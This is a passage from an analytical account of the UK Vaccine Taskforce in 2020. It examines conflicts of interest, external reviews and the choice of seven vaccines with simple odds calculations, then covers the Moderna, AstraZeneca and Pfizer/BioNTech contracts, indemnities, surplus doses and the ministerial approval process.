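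Dix's experts began work on the day he approached them, and some waited weeks for a contract. If the conflict-of-interest checks came as late as the contracts, some experts were assessing companies' confidential plans before anyone had looked at the experts' own interests.

The ban was also narrow. When Dix took the job, he was chairman of Touchlight, a biotechnology company working on DNA-based medicines. Labmate Online's *UK's Vaccine Taskforce Appoints Deputy Head* (2020) quotes Touchlight's chief executive as saying that the company's products in development included vaccines. Dix's team considered DNA vaccines, but the Taskforce ordered none. Bingham's statement can still be accurate, because Touchlight's vaccines need not have been for Covid-19. But a government order for any DNA vaccine would have been good publicity for a firm like Touchlight.

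Bates's position was more awkward. He was advising the government on how to build up the British vaccine industry while leading the industry's trade body, and a ban on owning shares would not have resolved that conflict. The Taskforce wanted him because he spoke for the industry's companies, and it could hardly have asked him to stop doing so. The main safeguard was therefore that ministers made the spending decisions.

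Officials did enforce the rules at least once, and Dix resented it. He had led the assessment of the GSK and Sanofi vaccine, but at a later meeting about it, Osgood made him leave the room because C4X had signed a deal with Sanofi. Dix objected that he had declared the deal and had no personal part in it, and that it had nothing to do with vaccines. He took this as one of several signs that civil servants suspected their industry colleagues of working for private gain, though he doesn't think the suspicion harmed the Taskforce's work.

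Osgood was probably right. Dix was executive chairman of C4X, which stood to earn money from Sanofi, and declaring an interest only tells others that they may need to act on it. The timing is more worrying than the exclusion. If C4X already had the deal when Dix's team assessed the vaccine, he should have handed that assessment to someone else.

### Reviews by Sykes and the Infrastructure and Projects Authority

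By June 2020 some people in government were suggesting that the team wasn't competent. Bingham decided the team needed protection, and asked Richard Sykes to review its strategy, its people and what it had done so far. He finished in July, and the Taskforce shared his review with ministers. Sykes concluded that "if anyone can do it, they can," and called the team "extremely high quality" and well suited to the task.

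Sykes had a reputation for speaking his mind. Bingham describes his review as independent, but she chose him herself and wanted it in order to answer her critics. Sykes's old company, Glaxo Wellcome, had become part of GSK. Dix had been a research director there, McCubbin was a GSK man, and GSK was one of the companies whose vaccine the Taskforce would soon agree to buy. Sykes had also led Imperial College and helped to found the Jenner Institute, the Oxford centre where scientists developed the AstraZeneca vaccine. His opinion of the team's qualifications still has some value, but it could not show that the team would succeed, because the Taskforce had not yet signed a contract for any vaccine.

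He reviewed the work again in December, when he could judge the vaccines the Taskforce had ordered. He approved of its choice to put Pfizer ahead of Moderna, which would probably have delivered up to four months later. His reservations were more about the country's preparations than about the team. Britain still had no plan for getting mRNA vaccines in future, although the most advanced ones were all made abroad, and he wanted the country to consider making antibodies in bulk.

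The second review appeared as the introduction to the UK Vaccine Taskforce's own end-of-year report, where one would not expect hard criticism. In it, Sykes quoted his July verdict but omitted a sentence that had begun "Time will tell as to the results". Four months later he became the Taskforce's chair.

The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which examined major government projects and reported to the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, carried out a more detached review at the end of November. Its reviewers concluded that the Taskforce's success was "founded on expertise and agility" and urged the government to study the lessons for future programmes. Their conclusion deserves more weight than Sykes's endorsement, because the authority worked for the departments that had been most sceptical of the Taskforce and had no obvious reason to flatter it. But the quotation comes from Bingham's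 statement, and she naturally chose a favourable passage.

The government was slow to follow the advice about lessons. In 2021 Nigel Boardman, a solicitor and a non-executive director of BEIS, reviewed the government's pandemic purchasing, including its purchase of vaccines. When he spoke to Bingham, she learned that BEIS had given him neither the authority's review nor the Taskforce's end-of-year report. He published his findings a day or two later.

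## The choice of seven vaccines from about 190

In May 2020, developers around the world were working on about 190 Covid-19 vaccines. Dix's team cut these to 30, then 23, then 15, and the Taskforce chose seven. Bingham gave these numbers to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry but did not list the candidates dropped at each stage.

### How the list shrank

The simplest rule was that a vaccine had to look likely to enter clinical trials during 2020, because a slower one could not be among the first generation used against the pandemic. Applying this rule took little scientific judgement, and it probably removed a large share of the 190.

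The Taskforce generally put a candidate through three reviews:

1. Reviewers studied the laboratory and animal results, and any from human trials, to judge whether the vaccine was likely to be safe.
2. They asked how likely it was to work, especially in the people most at risk from Covid-19, and whether the MHRA would approve it.
3. McCubbin's group asked whether the developer could make it quickly, to a high standard and in quantities for a whole population.

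Only the MHRA could decide that a vaccine was safe and effective, so the first two reviews were in effect forecasts of its decision. An MHRA specialist came to the early Steering Group meetings to advise on how long approvals might take. Dix's team brought its recommendations to the group as it finished them, and the group decided which to put to ministers.

Doubts about some companies' ability to make their vaccines at scale "knocked them out quite quickly", Bingham told the Science Museum's science director, Highfield, in an interview in *Coronavirus*. The best-documented case is the Imperial College vaccine, which Dix's team rejected in June. It used self-amplifying RNA, which copies itself inside the body's cells, so each person would need much less of it than of an ordinary mRNA vaccine. That should have made it easier to produce in bulk. But Imperial proposed separate supply chains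 for Britain and the European Union, which the team thought was a fragile arrangement. The Taskforce tried and failed to bring in GSK as a partner, and left the vaccine out.

The team was more lenient with two of the vaccines it chose. Sanofi was slow to develop its protein, so the reviewers mostly assessed its plans, although GSK had plenty of data on the adjuvant. Valneva planned its first human trial for December 2020, just inside the time limit, and the UK Vaccine Taskforce still listed its vaccine as preclinical in that month's report. Both vaccines were of older, well-understood types, which the Taskforce wanted represented. This was a reasonable exception, but the GSK/Sanofi vaccine then had the kind of problems that plans cannot reveal. The companies had to redesign it because of what Bingham describes as apparent mistakes in the protein's design and in dosing.

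### Why four types, and why price hardly mattered

Bingham described the selection to Highfield as a blend of "highly risky but more advanced" vaccines and less risky ones that were further behind. The protein and whole-virus vaccines were backups in case the faster types failed.

Choosing several types of vaccine had other advantages. Older people respond less well to vaccines, and nobody knew which type would suit them best. Some people who distrusted a new technology might accept a familiar one. If several vaccines worked, doctors could try combining them, and Britain could pass on spare doses to poorer countries through COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines.

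Bingham told the inquiry that price "was not a driver". A typical dose cost about £10, and the Taskforce's officials estimated the economic benefit of ending the pandemic at between £10 billion and £200 billion. Bingham thought the exercise was guesswork, and the wide range suggests she was right, but even the lowest figure was about twice what the Taskforce then expected to spend.

The Taskforce also could not have held a normal competition on price, because each company was the only source of its own vaccine and larger buyers wanted the same early doses. AstraZeneca, Janssen and GSK/Sanofi had promised to sell without profit during the pandemic. Valneva could not yet say what its vaccine would cost to make, so the parties agreed on a price of the actual cost plus a margin of 19.9%.

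Price did matter once it was high enough. The Taskforce also recommended AstraZeneca's antibody treatment, which belonged to a class of products that cost about £1,000 a dose and needed repeating. Bingham believes the cost was part of why the government refused it. Ministers could ignore price differences between vaccines because all were cheap compared with another month of restrictions.

### The odds with seven vaccines and with twelve

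Suppose that each of *n* vaccines has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and that the results are independent, meaning that one vaccine's failure tells you nothing about the next. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Bingham was told that a vaccine already in trials had a 15% chance of success. At that rate, the chance that all seven fail is 0.85 to the power of seven, or about 0.32, which leaves a 68% chance of at least one success. The first two rows of the table apply the same formula to other cases.

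| Assumption | One vaccine | Seven | Twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% each, independent | 15% | 68% | 86% |
| 10% each, independent | 10% | 52% | 72% |
| 15% each, all relying on one target (constructed example) | 15% | 46% | 49% |

Valneva and GSK/Sanofi had not started trials when the Taskforce chose them. If those two each had a 10% chance of success, the other five each had 15%, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 64%.

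It is optimistic to assume that the vaccines succeed or fail independently. The bottom row is an illustrative example, not an estimate from 2020. It supposes that every vaccine trains the immune system to attack the same part of the virus, and that there is a 50% chance that this approach works at all. If it works, each vaccine has a 30% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each vaccine still has a 15% chance overall (half of 30%), but the chance of at least one success among seven is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.7⁷), or about 46%. Adding more vaccines can never raise that chance above 50%.

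This may help explain why the Taskforce stopped at seven vaccines after first expecting to need up to 12. Bingham says that after the reviews the team concluded that seven would give it the diversity it wanted. If the risks had been independent, choosing seven instead of 12 would have lowered the chance of success by 18 percentage points, which is a lot given the harm each month of the pandemic did. In the constructed example, it lowers the chance by only about three points. The other five would presumably also have been weaker candidates, and they would have competed with the first seven for specialists, factories and trial volunteers. Bingham's statement does not mention any calculation of these probabilities, so the Taskforce may have relied on judgement.

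The Treasury's view also seems to have shifted. In April 2020 its officials advised the Chancellor to pursue as many vaccine projects as possible, according to Little's (2024) *Module 4 Corporate Witness Statement of His Majesty's Treasury*. By July they wanted a budget tight enough to make the Taskforce concentrate on the best candidates.

The seven vaccines were less diverse than their four types might suggest, because six relied on the spike protein alone. Valneva's contained the whole virus, so it might have provoked a broader immune response if the spike had been a poor target or had mutated. But Valneva could not produce it in bulk until later in 2021, after the date by which Bingham wanted the highest-risk groups protected.

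The vaccines shared other risks. An American law let the US government requisition the output of Moderna, Novavax and possibly Janssen. A successful lockdown could slow every British trial at once, because too few volunteers would catch the virus.

The MHRA eventually approved all seven. If each had had an independent 15% chance, the odds against that would have been more than 500,000 to one. It is much more likely that the odds quoted in May were too low for well-funded candidates picked by specialists, and that the spike was an excellent target for nearly every developer. Bingham calls the seven "precisely the right calls". Avoiding Imperial's vaccine supports her, but seven successes that share a cause are weaker evidence of skill than seven independent ones would be. The vaccines differed mostly in when they arrived.

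### The seven orders

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, the expert body that advises on who should receive vaccines, had told the Taskforce by July that its priorities were older people, frontline health workers and younger adults with serious medical conditions. These groups came to about 30 million people, so the Taskforce ordered 60 million doses of each of three two-dose vaccines and 30 million of Janssen's, which might need only one dose. It ordered only 40 million doses from Pfizer/BioNTech because the companies would not guarantee more.

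Some contract dates below are the month of signing, taken from Bingham. Others are the day the Treasury minister approved binding terms, taken from Little, and signing did not always follow quickly. Most of the information on the vaccines' use, up to June 2022, comes from Hugo Keith, lead counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

| Vaccine | Type | First order (doses) | Binding contract | MHRA approval | Use in Britain |
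| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | Adenovirus | 100 million | Late August 2020 | 30 December 2020 | From 4 January 2021 |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 40 million | October 2020 | 2 December 2020 | From 8 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 7 million | November 2020 | 8 January 2021 | From April 2021 |
| Janssen | Adenovirus | 30 million | Treasury approval 11 January 2021 | 28 May 2021 | None |
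| Novavax | Protein with adjuvant | 60 million | Treasury approval 22 October 2020 | February 2022 | None by June 2022 |
| GSK/Sanofi | Protein with adjuvant | 60 million | Treasury approval 11 September 2020 | December 2022 | None by June 2022; recommended as a booster for over-75s in 2023 |
| Valneva | Whole inactivated virus | 60 million | Treasury approval 11 September 2020 | After the government had cancelled the order | None |

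The Taskforce nearly added an eighth vaccine, CureVac's mRNA product, after Bingham left. The Treasury minister approved terms in February 2021, but CureVac withdrew its application for approval that October and the Taskforce never signed a final contract.

Counting one dose per person for Janssen and two for the rest, the seven orders could have vaccinated about 193 million people, more than six times the target group. At a 15% chance of success each, they would on average have yielded enough for about 29 million people, almost exactly the size of the target group, though the match is probably a coincidence. The Taskforce was far more likely to end up with either nothing or much more than it needed than with an amount near that average, because most of the orders had to be large enough to cover the whole group alone.

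### The small order from Moderna

Moderna was the obvious company to back in early 2020. It designed its vaccine within two days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence and made the first trial batch 25 days later. In March its chief executive spoke to Vallance and a senior Treasury official. Rishi Sunak, the Chancellor, later withdrew from commercial decisions about the company because of a family holding in it, and left them to Steve Barclay, the Chief Secretary.

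Moderna told ministers that Britain could be the first country outside the United States to receive its vaccine if they paid for the doses in full immediately. Britain would lose all the money if the vaccine failed. Barclay approved a mandate to negotiate for up to 20 million doses. On 23 May the Treasury approved an advance of £62 million so that BEIS could sign quickly.

BEIS never used it, because the talks paused. Bingham had just arrived, and Dix's team doubted that the doses would come. Moderna had never brought a product to market, its first priority was the American supply, and it was reluctant to give details about the Swiss factory that would make the British doses. Dix came to believe that Britain would get no meaningful quantity before the middle of 2021. Bingham also consulted Moncef Slaoui, who ran the American vaccine programme and had been on Moderna's board, and he was sure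 that the company could increase production but less sure when other countries would benefit.

The Taskforce turned down a contract worth several hundred million dollars and agreed provisional terms with Moderna for 7 million doses, enough for 3.5 million people. Moderna would guarantee only 5 million of these from late spring 2021. Britain paid part of the price in advance, with the rest due only on approval and delivery. In October the Taskforce recommended that ministers make a small purchase in case the Oxford or Pfizer vaccine failed. By the time ministers considered the binding terms on 16 November, Moderna had reported strong trial results, and both leading suppliers were having trouble with manufacturing.

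Moderna's vaccine was also the second mRNA vaccine in the portfolio, which limited its value as insurance. If Pfizer's had failed because mRNA vaccines did not work, Moderna's would very probably have failed too. A second mRNA supplier was useful mainly if Pfizer had trouble making or delivering its doses, but Moderna's weakness was supply.

Bingham says that events proved Dix right about the timing, but he was only roughly right. Britain began using Moderna's vaccine in April 2021, and the company had offered a small number of extra doses for January. Britain had also refused the deal that promised it an early place in the queue, so its later place doesn't prove that the promise was worthless. Refusing the deal still looks sound for a buyer with limited money and another supplier that answered questions.

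The response to the January offer is harder to defend. On 18 December the Taskforce advised ministers to decline the extra doses, arguing that the AstraZeneca order could cover the whole population and that the Janssen and Novavax vaccines would follow in the spring and summer. Treasury officials instead advised Barclay to wait until January, because Moderna's vaccine was better known than Janssen's or Novavax's and the MHRA had not yet approved AstraZeneca's. Britain used neither Janssen's nor Novavax's vaccine in its main campaign. In this case the Treasury understood the value of a spare vaccine better than the Taskforce did. Keith gives the first Moderna order as 17 million doses, which probably includes an addition made after the Taskforce's December report. The government later bought another 60 million.

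### The 30 million doses that did not arrive in September

The Oxford order was largely in place before Bingham became chair. The government had paid £2.2 million for Oxford's first trials. In April the university was looking for a company to manufacture the vaccine and negotiated with Merck, an American firm. Treasury officials feared that an exclusive worldwide licence would leave British supply dependent on a single foreign company. Johnson wrote to the university, and Sunak telephoned its vice-chancellor on 24 April to explain the government's aims. The talks with Merck ended that month, and Oxford chose AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish company.

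The provisional agreement promised Britain 100 million doses, with 30 million proposed for September. The government would cover AstraZeneca's costs in advance and could not recover the money if the vaccine failed. The terms that Treasury officials put to Sunak in May required the company only to use its best reasonable efforts to make the 100 million doses in Britain by the end of the year. This was probably the most that any manufacturer could honestly have offered for a product it had never made, but ministers and the public thought the agreement set a delivery date.

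By June, poor yields in industrial tanks had put the September delivery out of reach and made even 30 million doses by December look very unlikely. Bingham complains that people had treated the best case as the forecast.

The trials also fell behind schedule. Lockdown cut infections so sharply that Oxford had to wait longer for a result, and it lost its early lead to companies running trials in the United States. In September, Oxford and AstraZeneca paused the trials worldwide after a British volunteer fell seriously ill. The MHRA soon judged that the vaccine was probably not the cause and let the British trial resume, but the regulator in the United States formally halted the trial there.

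The missing doses mattered less in September than the headlines implied, because nobody could have used them before the MHRA approved the vaccine on 30 December. They would have mattered a great deal in January, when 30 million doses would have been enough to give almost everyone in the priority groups a first injection. England finished offering vaccination to those groups on 12 April. Having the doses in January might have brought that date forward by some weeks, though the NHS would still have needed the staff to give the injections.

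Ministers considered the final AstraZeneca contract on 27 August, when everyone involved knew that the September figure would not be met. Treasury officials warned Barclay that the government might end up with too many doses, but advised him to approve the contract because the benefit of early vaccination outweighed that risk. They proved right about both the surplus and the benefit. Doctors later linked the vaccine to very rare blood clots; Bingham cites a study that found 73 extra cases for every 10 million people vaccinated. In spring 2021 the MHRA advised against offering it to people under 30, who would have had no vaccine without a second supplier. The Taskforce asked Pfizer for another 20 million doses, and by mid-2022 Britain had almost stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine.

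### What it cost and what was left over

By December 2020 the seven agreements had a potential cost of £3.7 billion, or a little over £10 a dose, not counting the cost of giving the injections. The amount at immediate risk if the vaccines failed was smaller. The government had agreed to pay £914 million in advance under the five contracts it had signed by 8 December, and had committed another £302 million to manufacturing projects. The advance payments equalled less than two days of the pandemic's estimated cost to the economy.

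Four of the seven vaccines played no part in the main campaign. By September 2022 people in Britain had received just over 150 million doses, almost all of them from Pfizer, AstraZeneca or Moderna. The government had secured 357 million doses in 2020, more than twice as many, and had since ordered many more from Pfizer and Moderna.

Bingham thinks the government was wrong to keep buying mRNA vaccines instead of using the other types it had ordered. She says it spent about £2 billion more on Pfizer's original vaccine after she left. But she also recalls that Janssen had set a condition that Britain would not use its vaccine for boosters. By July 2021, less than two months after the MHRA approved Janssen's vaccine, every adult had been offered a first dose of another vaccine, so nearly all the remaining doses to give were boosters. Novavax's vaccine did not get approval until February 2022.

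In 2023 the UK Health Security Agency, which had taken over vaccine supply, demanded that Novavax return $112.5 million paid in advance. The agency and Novavax were still discussing the demand in August 2024. Bingham thinks it was improper. The Treasury also approved write-offs for doses that the health department had to throw away, although Little gives no total.

The best available figure for the surplus is a Treasury forecast from March 2022 that Britain would have 75 million unwanted doses by the end of the year, worth £1.4 billion, on top of those it had promised to give away. That is almost £19 a dose, well above the 2020 average, so much of the surplus probably came from the later booster orders. The Chief Secretary had warned in January about large volumes of spare mRNA vaccine, but he was worried about a different decision from the one Bingham's team had made. The Taskforce bought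 too much in 2020 because it did not know which vaccines would work, whereas in late 2021, as the Omicron variant was spreading, the government knew that the vaccines worked but not how often people would need them or how many would turn up.

### Whether Britain should have bought so much

Little calls the surplus a known risk of the strategy and says that the bets "undoubtedly paid off". The Treasury approved the orders, so it was also defending its own decision, though it does not usually excuse waste. Rayo's *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a "success story"*, a radio news site's summary of the inquiry's final report on vaccines, says the report cited a study which estimated that vaccination saved nearly half a million lives in England and Scotland. That figure covers the whole vaccination campaign and does not show that Britain needed seven orders, since the campaign relied on three vaccines.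 But nobody could have known in July 2020 which three those would be, and cancelling the apparently spare orders then might easily have meant cancelling Pfizer's.

The stronger objection is that other countries needed the doses. In early 2021 there were too few for everyone, and a British contract gave Britain priority for doses even when it had no use for them. The Taskforce could answer that its early money had also helped to create supply. By December 2020 AstraZeneca had agreed to supply three billion doses worldwide in 2021, more than twice as many as any other developer. This is a good defence of placing the orders, but a weaker defence of keeping them once the first vaccines had worked.

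The government began discussing its surplus vaccine doses in February 2021, when the Foreign Office proposed offering at least 80% of them to COVAX. Johnson agreed in principle to share the majority. The Treasury then spent months on the question of who would pay. It preferred to transfer Britain's right to buy, so that another country would buy the doses from the supplier instead. But the supplier might charge a fee, and the new buyer might not accept the British price. Giving away doses that Britain had already received was simpler, but the cost counted as foreign aid. The Treasury insisted that it come out of the aid budget, which the government had recently cut to 0.5% of national income, so vaccine donations competed with other aid to poor countries.

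In June 2021 Johnson promised the G7, a group of rich democracies, that Britain would donate 100 million doses within a year. Only 5 million were due by the end of September and 30 million by the end of December. Most of the total was to be made up of 50 million doses from AstraZeneca, 20 million from Janssen, 15 million from Novavax and 10 million of mRNA vaccine. By March 2022 Britain had donated 32 million, according to an industry analysis that Bingham cites, and was not among the top tenth of donors per head. She thinks it gave too little. Johnson had made getting vaccines to other countries one of her three goals, but most of the shortfall was a political choice made after she had left.

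Britain also bought from COVAX, which was open to rich countries as well as poor ones. In March 2021 the scheme offered Britain Novavax doses. Treasury officials advised against ordering them, but Barclay wanted the extra security and opted in. Britain moved to secure 14.7 million doses in June, the month Johnson made his promise to the G7. The following February, ministers agreed to give all of them away and count them towards the 100 million.

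## The Pfizer/BioNTech contract and who had to approve it

In the popular account, the Taskforce bypassed government departments. It would have been most likely to do so in the Pfizer/BioNTech deal, because Bingham's team had about a day to settle part of it and another government seemed about to take the doses. The deal secured the first Covid vaccine that anyone in Britain received.

Pfizer, an American drug company, and BioNTech, a much smaller German one, had worked together on flu vaccines since 2018 and extended the partnership to Covid-19 in 2020. Bingham approached BioNTech in May, and by July they had agreed heads of terms (a preliminary and usually non-binding agreement) on price, volume and delivery dates. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Britain committed more than $800 million and agreed to buy 40 million doses, though she doesn't recall the exact details. The 40 million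 figure is certain only for the October contract, so the July order may have been smaller. At 40 million doses, the price would be at least $20 each, well above the Taskforce's average of a little over £10. Treasury officials remarked on the high cost but, according to Little, advised that the deal was good value because a working vaccine would help the economy so much.

Just before the signing, Pfizer and BioNTech each called to warn that the Trump administration planned to requisition all the available doses under the Defense Production Act, the American law that also threatened several of the Taskforce's other orders. To secure its position, Britain would have to agree within 24 hours to binding wording on an indemnity, a promise by the government to cover the companies' legal liability if the vaccine caused harm.

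On 14 July Bingham called Rishi Sunak, the Chancellor, and Philip Duffy, the senior Treasury official responsible for vaccine purchases. According to Little, that call was the Treasury's first involvement in the deal. Officials sent their advice to Steve Barclay, the Chief Secretary, the same day. Elliott and McTernan settled the wording in time, and Britain became the first country to sign heads of terms with Pfizer and BioNTech.

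The companies had an interest in hurrying Britain when they warned that the United States was about to take all the doses, and neither Bingham nor Little mentions any independent check on the warning. It is also unclear how an indemnity would have protected British doses from an American requisition, though it presumably gave the companies a legal commitment to cite. But even if the warning was a bluff, Britain risked little by believing it, because it would owe nothing under the indemnity unless people received the vaccine.

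Ministers approved the full contract on 6 October, without conditions, and the parties signed it that month. On 9 November the companies announced that the vaccine had worked in a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers. Bingham gives the efficacy announced that day as more than 95%, but she seems to have merged two announcements. The companies reported more than 90% that day and 95% later in the month.

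### Who approved the July indemnity

The panel of four ministers that later approved the vaccine contracts first met on 27 August, so someone else must have approved the indemnity in July.

Treasury rules required a Treasury minister to consent explicitly to any indemnity in a government contract. Little says the Treasury approved the Pfizer deal within 36 hours but doesn't name the minister. It was probably Barclay, who received the advice and approved the provisional terms for Valneva and GSK/Sanofi three days later. The minister who approved the deal at BEIS was probably Sharma, the Business Secretary. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the government decided funding case by case before August, and that he had personally examined the Pfizer liability. Hugo Keith, the inquiry's lead counsel, put it to him that the indemnities "went to the Prime Minister". Sharma did not dispute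 this, but he went on to answer a different question, about whether the indemnities had been too generous.

Bingham's figure of 24 hours differs from Little's 36. They may have counted from different moments, or the Treasury may have been approving the whole deal rather than just the indemnity.

The speed depended on officials' earlier work. Bingham had warned Johnson, Sharma and other ministers that they would need to be ready to sign such wording. Sharma had sent back the first estimate of the potential liability because its range was too wide. Officials revised it after the health department told them which groups would not get the vaccine at first.

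The Taskforce does not seem to have avoided anyone's approval. Bingham needed the same consent as any official, but her position got her a quick hearing, because she could telephone the Chancellor instead of waiting for a written request to pass up through two departments.

The paperwork may have been shorter than usual. Jones told the inquiry that every investment proposal required a full business case, but Little says the Treasury accepted short documents for urgent requests, particularly very early in the pandemic. She doesn't say whether it did so for Pfizer in July. Both accounts could be accurate if the full case came later, with the binding contract.

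Ministers also refused the vaccine manufacturers' request for statutory immunity, which would have stopped injured people from suing them. American law gave the manufacturers something close to this. In Britain it would probably have required an Act of Parliament, and ministers followed their officials' advice to offer indemnities instead. An injured person could still sue the company, and the government would repay the company's damages and legal costs in the circumstances covered by the contract.

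This was still a large concession, and Little accepts that the government took on a much higher share of the risk than it normally would. Some companies asked for protection even against the results of their own negligence, and the Treasury agreed to unusual terms when it thought refusing might lose the vaccine. Sharma denies that ministers were over-generous, saying that even the lowest estimate of the benefit was many times the greatest liability. But the greatest liability was also an estimate, because the National Audit Office found that four of the first five contracts put no cap on what the government might have to pay.

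MPs received formal notice of the Pfizer indemnity only on the day vaccination began. Zahawi (2020), the junior minister in charge of the roll-out, informed them in *Tuesday 8th December 2020* of the liabilities the government had taken on under the contract. This was nearly five months after the July agreement, so MPs had less chance to influence the commitment than anyone else who would normally examine it.

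Ministers had also left Britain free to negotiate with Pfizer by deciding earlier not to join the European Commission's vaccine purchasing scheme. The Commission invited Britain to join in June 2020, and Treasury officials recommended accepting because of the scheme's bargaining power. But Bingham says that Britain would have had no say in which vaccines the scheme bought, would have had to abandon its negotiations with AstraZeneca, and could not have talked to any company that the Commission was talking to. Barclay, the Treasury officials' own minister, doubted that joining was worth giving up control. Sharma agreed, and they turned down the invitation, which suited the Taskforce.

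### The budget and the complaint to Johnson

In the same weeks, the Taskforce and the Treasury were arguing about the budget for the whole programme. In early June Bingham's team had estimated that it would need about £5 billion by the end of 2022. She admits that the estimate involved a lot of guesswork, because the team did not yet know which vaccines it would buy, how many doses it would need or what they would cost.

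The business case assumed up to 12 vaccines at an average of £294 million each, or about £3.5 billion, and also covered factories, trials and staff. BEIS put the chance of developing a successful vaccine, delivering it on schedule and getting it to the public at between 26% and 77%. That range was too wide to establish by calculation that £5 billion was the right amount. The estimate for each vaccine was also too low, as by December the seven deals averaged nearly £530 million each.

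BEIS submitted the case to the Treasury on 3 July, and a panel chaired by Little examined it on 17 July. Five days later Bingham complained to the Prime Minister that approval was taking too long. Little, who says the Treasury had not heard this complaint before, met her the next day. They agreed that Treasury officials would join the Steering Group's meetings and that the two sides would settle the case within a week. Barclay received a revised version on 29 July and approved £5.23 billion on 31 July. Negotiations over the conditions continued until a settlement in September, which is why Jones could date the approval to July and Bingham to September.

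Little chaired the July panel, so she was defending her own work when she answered Bingham's criticism, but her case is reasonable. The Taskforce had changed its request several times in two weeks, including the total. Meanwhile, the Treasury had approved every individual bid from the Taskforce, often within 24 to 48 hours, for a total of £1.3 billion. Sharma also thought the government had agreed the budget quickly by its usual standards.

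Bingham was right that the benefit calculations were not worth a long argument. But the Treasury was also worried about who would approve each deal. It considered the Taskforce's original proposals "highly novel" and feared that it could not answer to Parliament for the money under them. In the last week of July, officials from both sides revised the case to give these decisions to a Ministerial Investment Panel. Bingham had complained about the month it took to reach this arrangement, but she later described the resulting process as efficient and "procedurally robust".

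The settlement gave the Taskforce three years' money at once, though departments normally get budgets for several years only in a general spending review. The Taskforce could move money between years, and between day-to-day spending and investment, without asking the Treasury each time. The Treasury raised the total to £6.1 billion in November and £9.35 billion the following July.

Even small purchases had needed legal authority. In June, BEIS did not yet have Parliament's authority to spend money on Covid-19 vaccines, so Little had to approve an advance from a contingency fund before the Taskforce could buy £5.67 million of glass vials and stoppers.

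### From the experts to the four ministers

By October, when the final Pfizer contract was ready, large purchases went through an established process. Dix's team and the Steering Group first recommended a vaccine. McTernan then negotiated the contract while Elliott oversaw the business case, which was often more than 100 pages long. The BEIS investment committee reviewed the case, and the department's permanent secretary had to approve it as accounting officer. The Ministerial Investment Panel then made the decision.

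Sharma chaired the panel. Its other members were Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary; Barclay, for the Treasury; and Lord Agnew, the Cabinet Office minister responsible for government efficiency. The panel met eight times at short notice between 27 August and 31 December. Bingham, Elliott and McTernan attended to answer questions, but only the ministers could commit the money.

BEIS, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office would normally have approved a large contract one after another, and each could have sent it back with new questions. The panel settled the questions and approvals in one meeting. Because Barclay took part, the Treasury also shared responsibility for the purchase and could not later treat it as another department's mistake. Sharma thinks the government should set up such a panel at the start of any similar emergency.

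By 8 December the panel had approved all the vaccine contracts. Treasury officials had been attending the Taskforce's meetings and could raise objections before a contract reached ministers, so the panel's approval was not necessarily a formality. The officials also advised Barclay separately on the deals, and in December they disagreed with the Taskforce about Moderna's extra doses.

Scientific evidence was a weaker part of the process. Bingham complains that the standard business case has strategic, economic, commercial and management sections but no scientific one. The National Audit Office separately noted that the Taskforce's assessments did not score vaccines on a common scale, which made the choices harder to compare. Officials replied that ministers took the decisions one at a time as information arrived, so they could not rank the different types of vaccine. That is fair, but a short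 scientific section in a standard form would have helped four ministers who were not vaccine experts. Instead, they received pages of economic estimates that Bingham considered speculation, and the decision depended largely on whether they trusted Dix's team.

The government changed its ordinary controls as follows:

| Control | Usual practice at BEIS | Practice for the Taskforce | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
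| Full business case | Required | Required, except for some urgent early requests | Mostly kept |
| Accounting officer's assessment | Required | Required | Kept |
| Treasury minister's consent to indemnities | Required | Required | Kept |
| BEIS investment committee | About four weeks | Seven to nine days for investments above £150 million; a new panel of officials took smaller ones | Shortened or replaced |
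| Treasury approval | Above £70 million | Above £150 million, or for unusual spending of any size | Loosened |
| Cabinet Office check on commercial spending | Above £10 million | Above £50 million | Loosened |
| Ministers' approval of large contracts | One department after another | One joint meeting | Merged |
| Competition between bidders | Normal | Impractical, since each vaccine had one supplier | Removed |

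The government fully removed only one of these controls, competitive bidding. The higher spending limits made no difference to the Pfizer contract because its value was far above all of them. The time saved on a purchase of that size came from the faster committee and the single meeting of ministers.

### What "reporting directly to the Prime Minister" meant

The other main reason for thinking the Taskforce stood outside the departments is that Bingham reported directly to Johnson. A 2020 UK government press release, *Government's Vaccines Taskforce has worked "decisively" and at "great pace"*, described her as "reporting directly to the Prime Minister and working under" BEIS. People tend to remember only the first half of that description. DSIT told the inquiry that the Taskforce "was not independent from Government" because it reported and was accountable to ministers.

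Bingham's account is closer to DSIT's than one might expect. She says she did not have "a great deal of interaction" with Johnson, though she occasionally sent him text or WhatsApp messages about progress and sometimes attended meetings he chaired. She spoke most weekends to Sharma, who answered to Parliament for the Taskforce. She also attended meetings of the cabinet committee on the pandemic response, usually chaired by Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister. The Cabinet Office made BEIS officials send it a spreadsheet of the Taskforce's progress twice a week, which she thought a waste of time.

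She does say that she never had reason to doubt the Taskforce's independence. She seems to mean that nobody told her team what to recommend, which is compatible with DSIT's point that the team could not spend public money on its own authority.

The line to Johnson was most useful when something went wrong. After Bingham complained to him about the budget on 22 July, she met one of the Treasury's most senior officials the next day and had an approved budget nine days later. Officials knew she could complain to him again, which probably made them quicker to answer her at other times. Sharma told the inquiry that the link was "very important", and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of an arrangement that bypassed him. But even in July, Johnson's support did not exempt the Taskforce from the Treasury's conditions.

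Responsibility for the Taskforce was less clear than its admirers suggest. DSIT lists a "single point of accountability", which it describes as a full-time expert leader, among the reasons for the Taskforce's success. The National Audit Office found two separate reporting lines. Bingham set the strategy and reported to the Prime Minister, but was not accountable to either BEIS or the health department. Elliott was responsible for the Taskforce's performance and reported to the BEIS accounting officer. According to Jones, Elliott formally took on this role on 2 June, but the auditors say the government did not agree the details of his responsibilities until November. By then BEIS had signed most of the large contracts. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* likewise says formal accountability ran through the usual civil service procedures.

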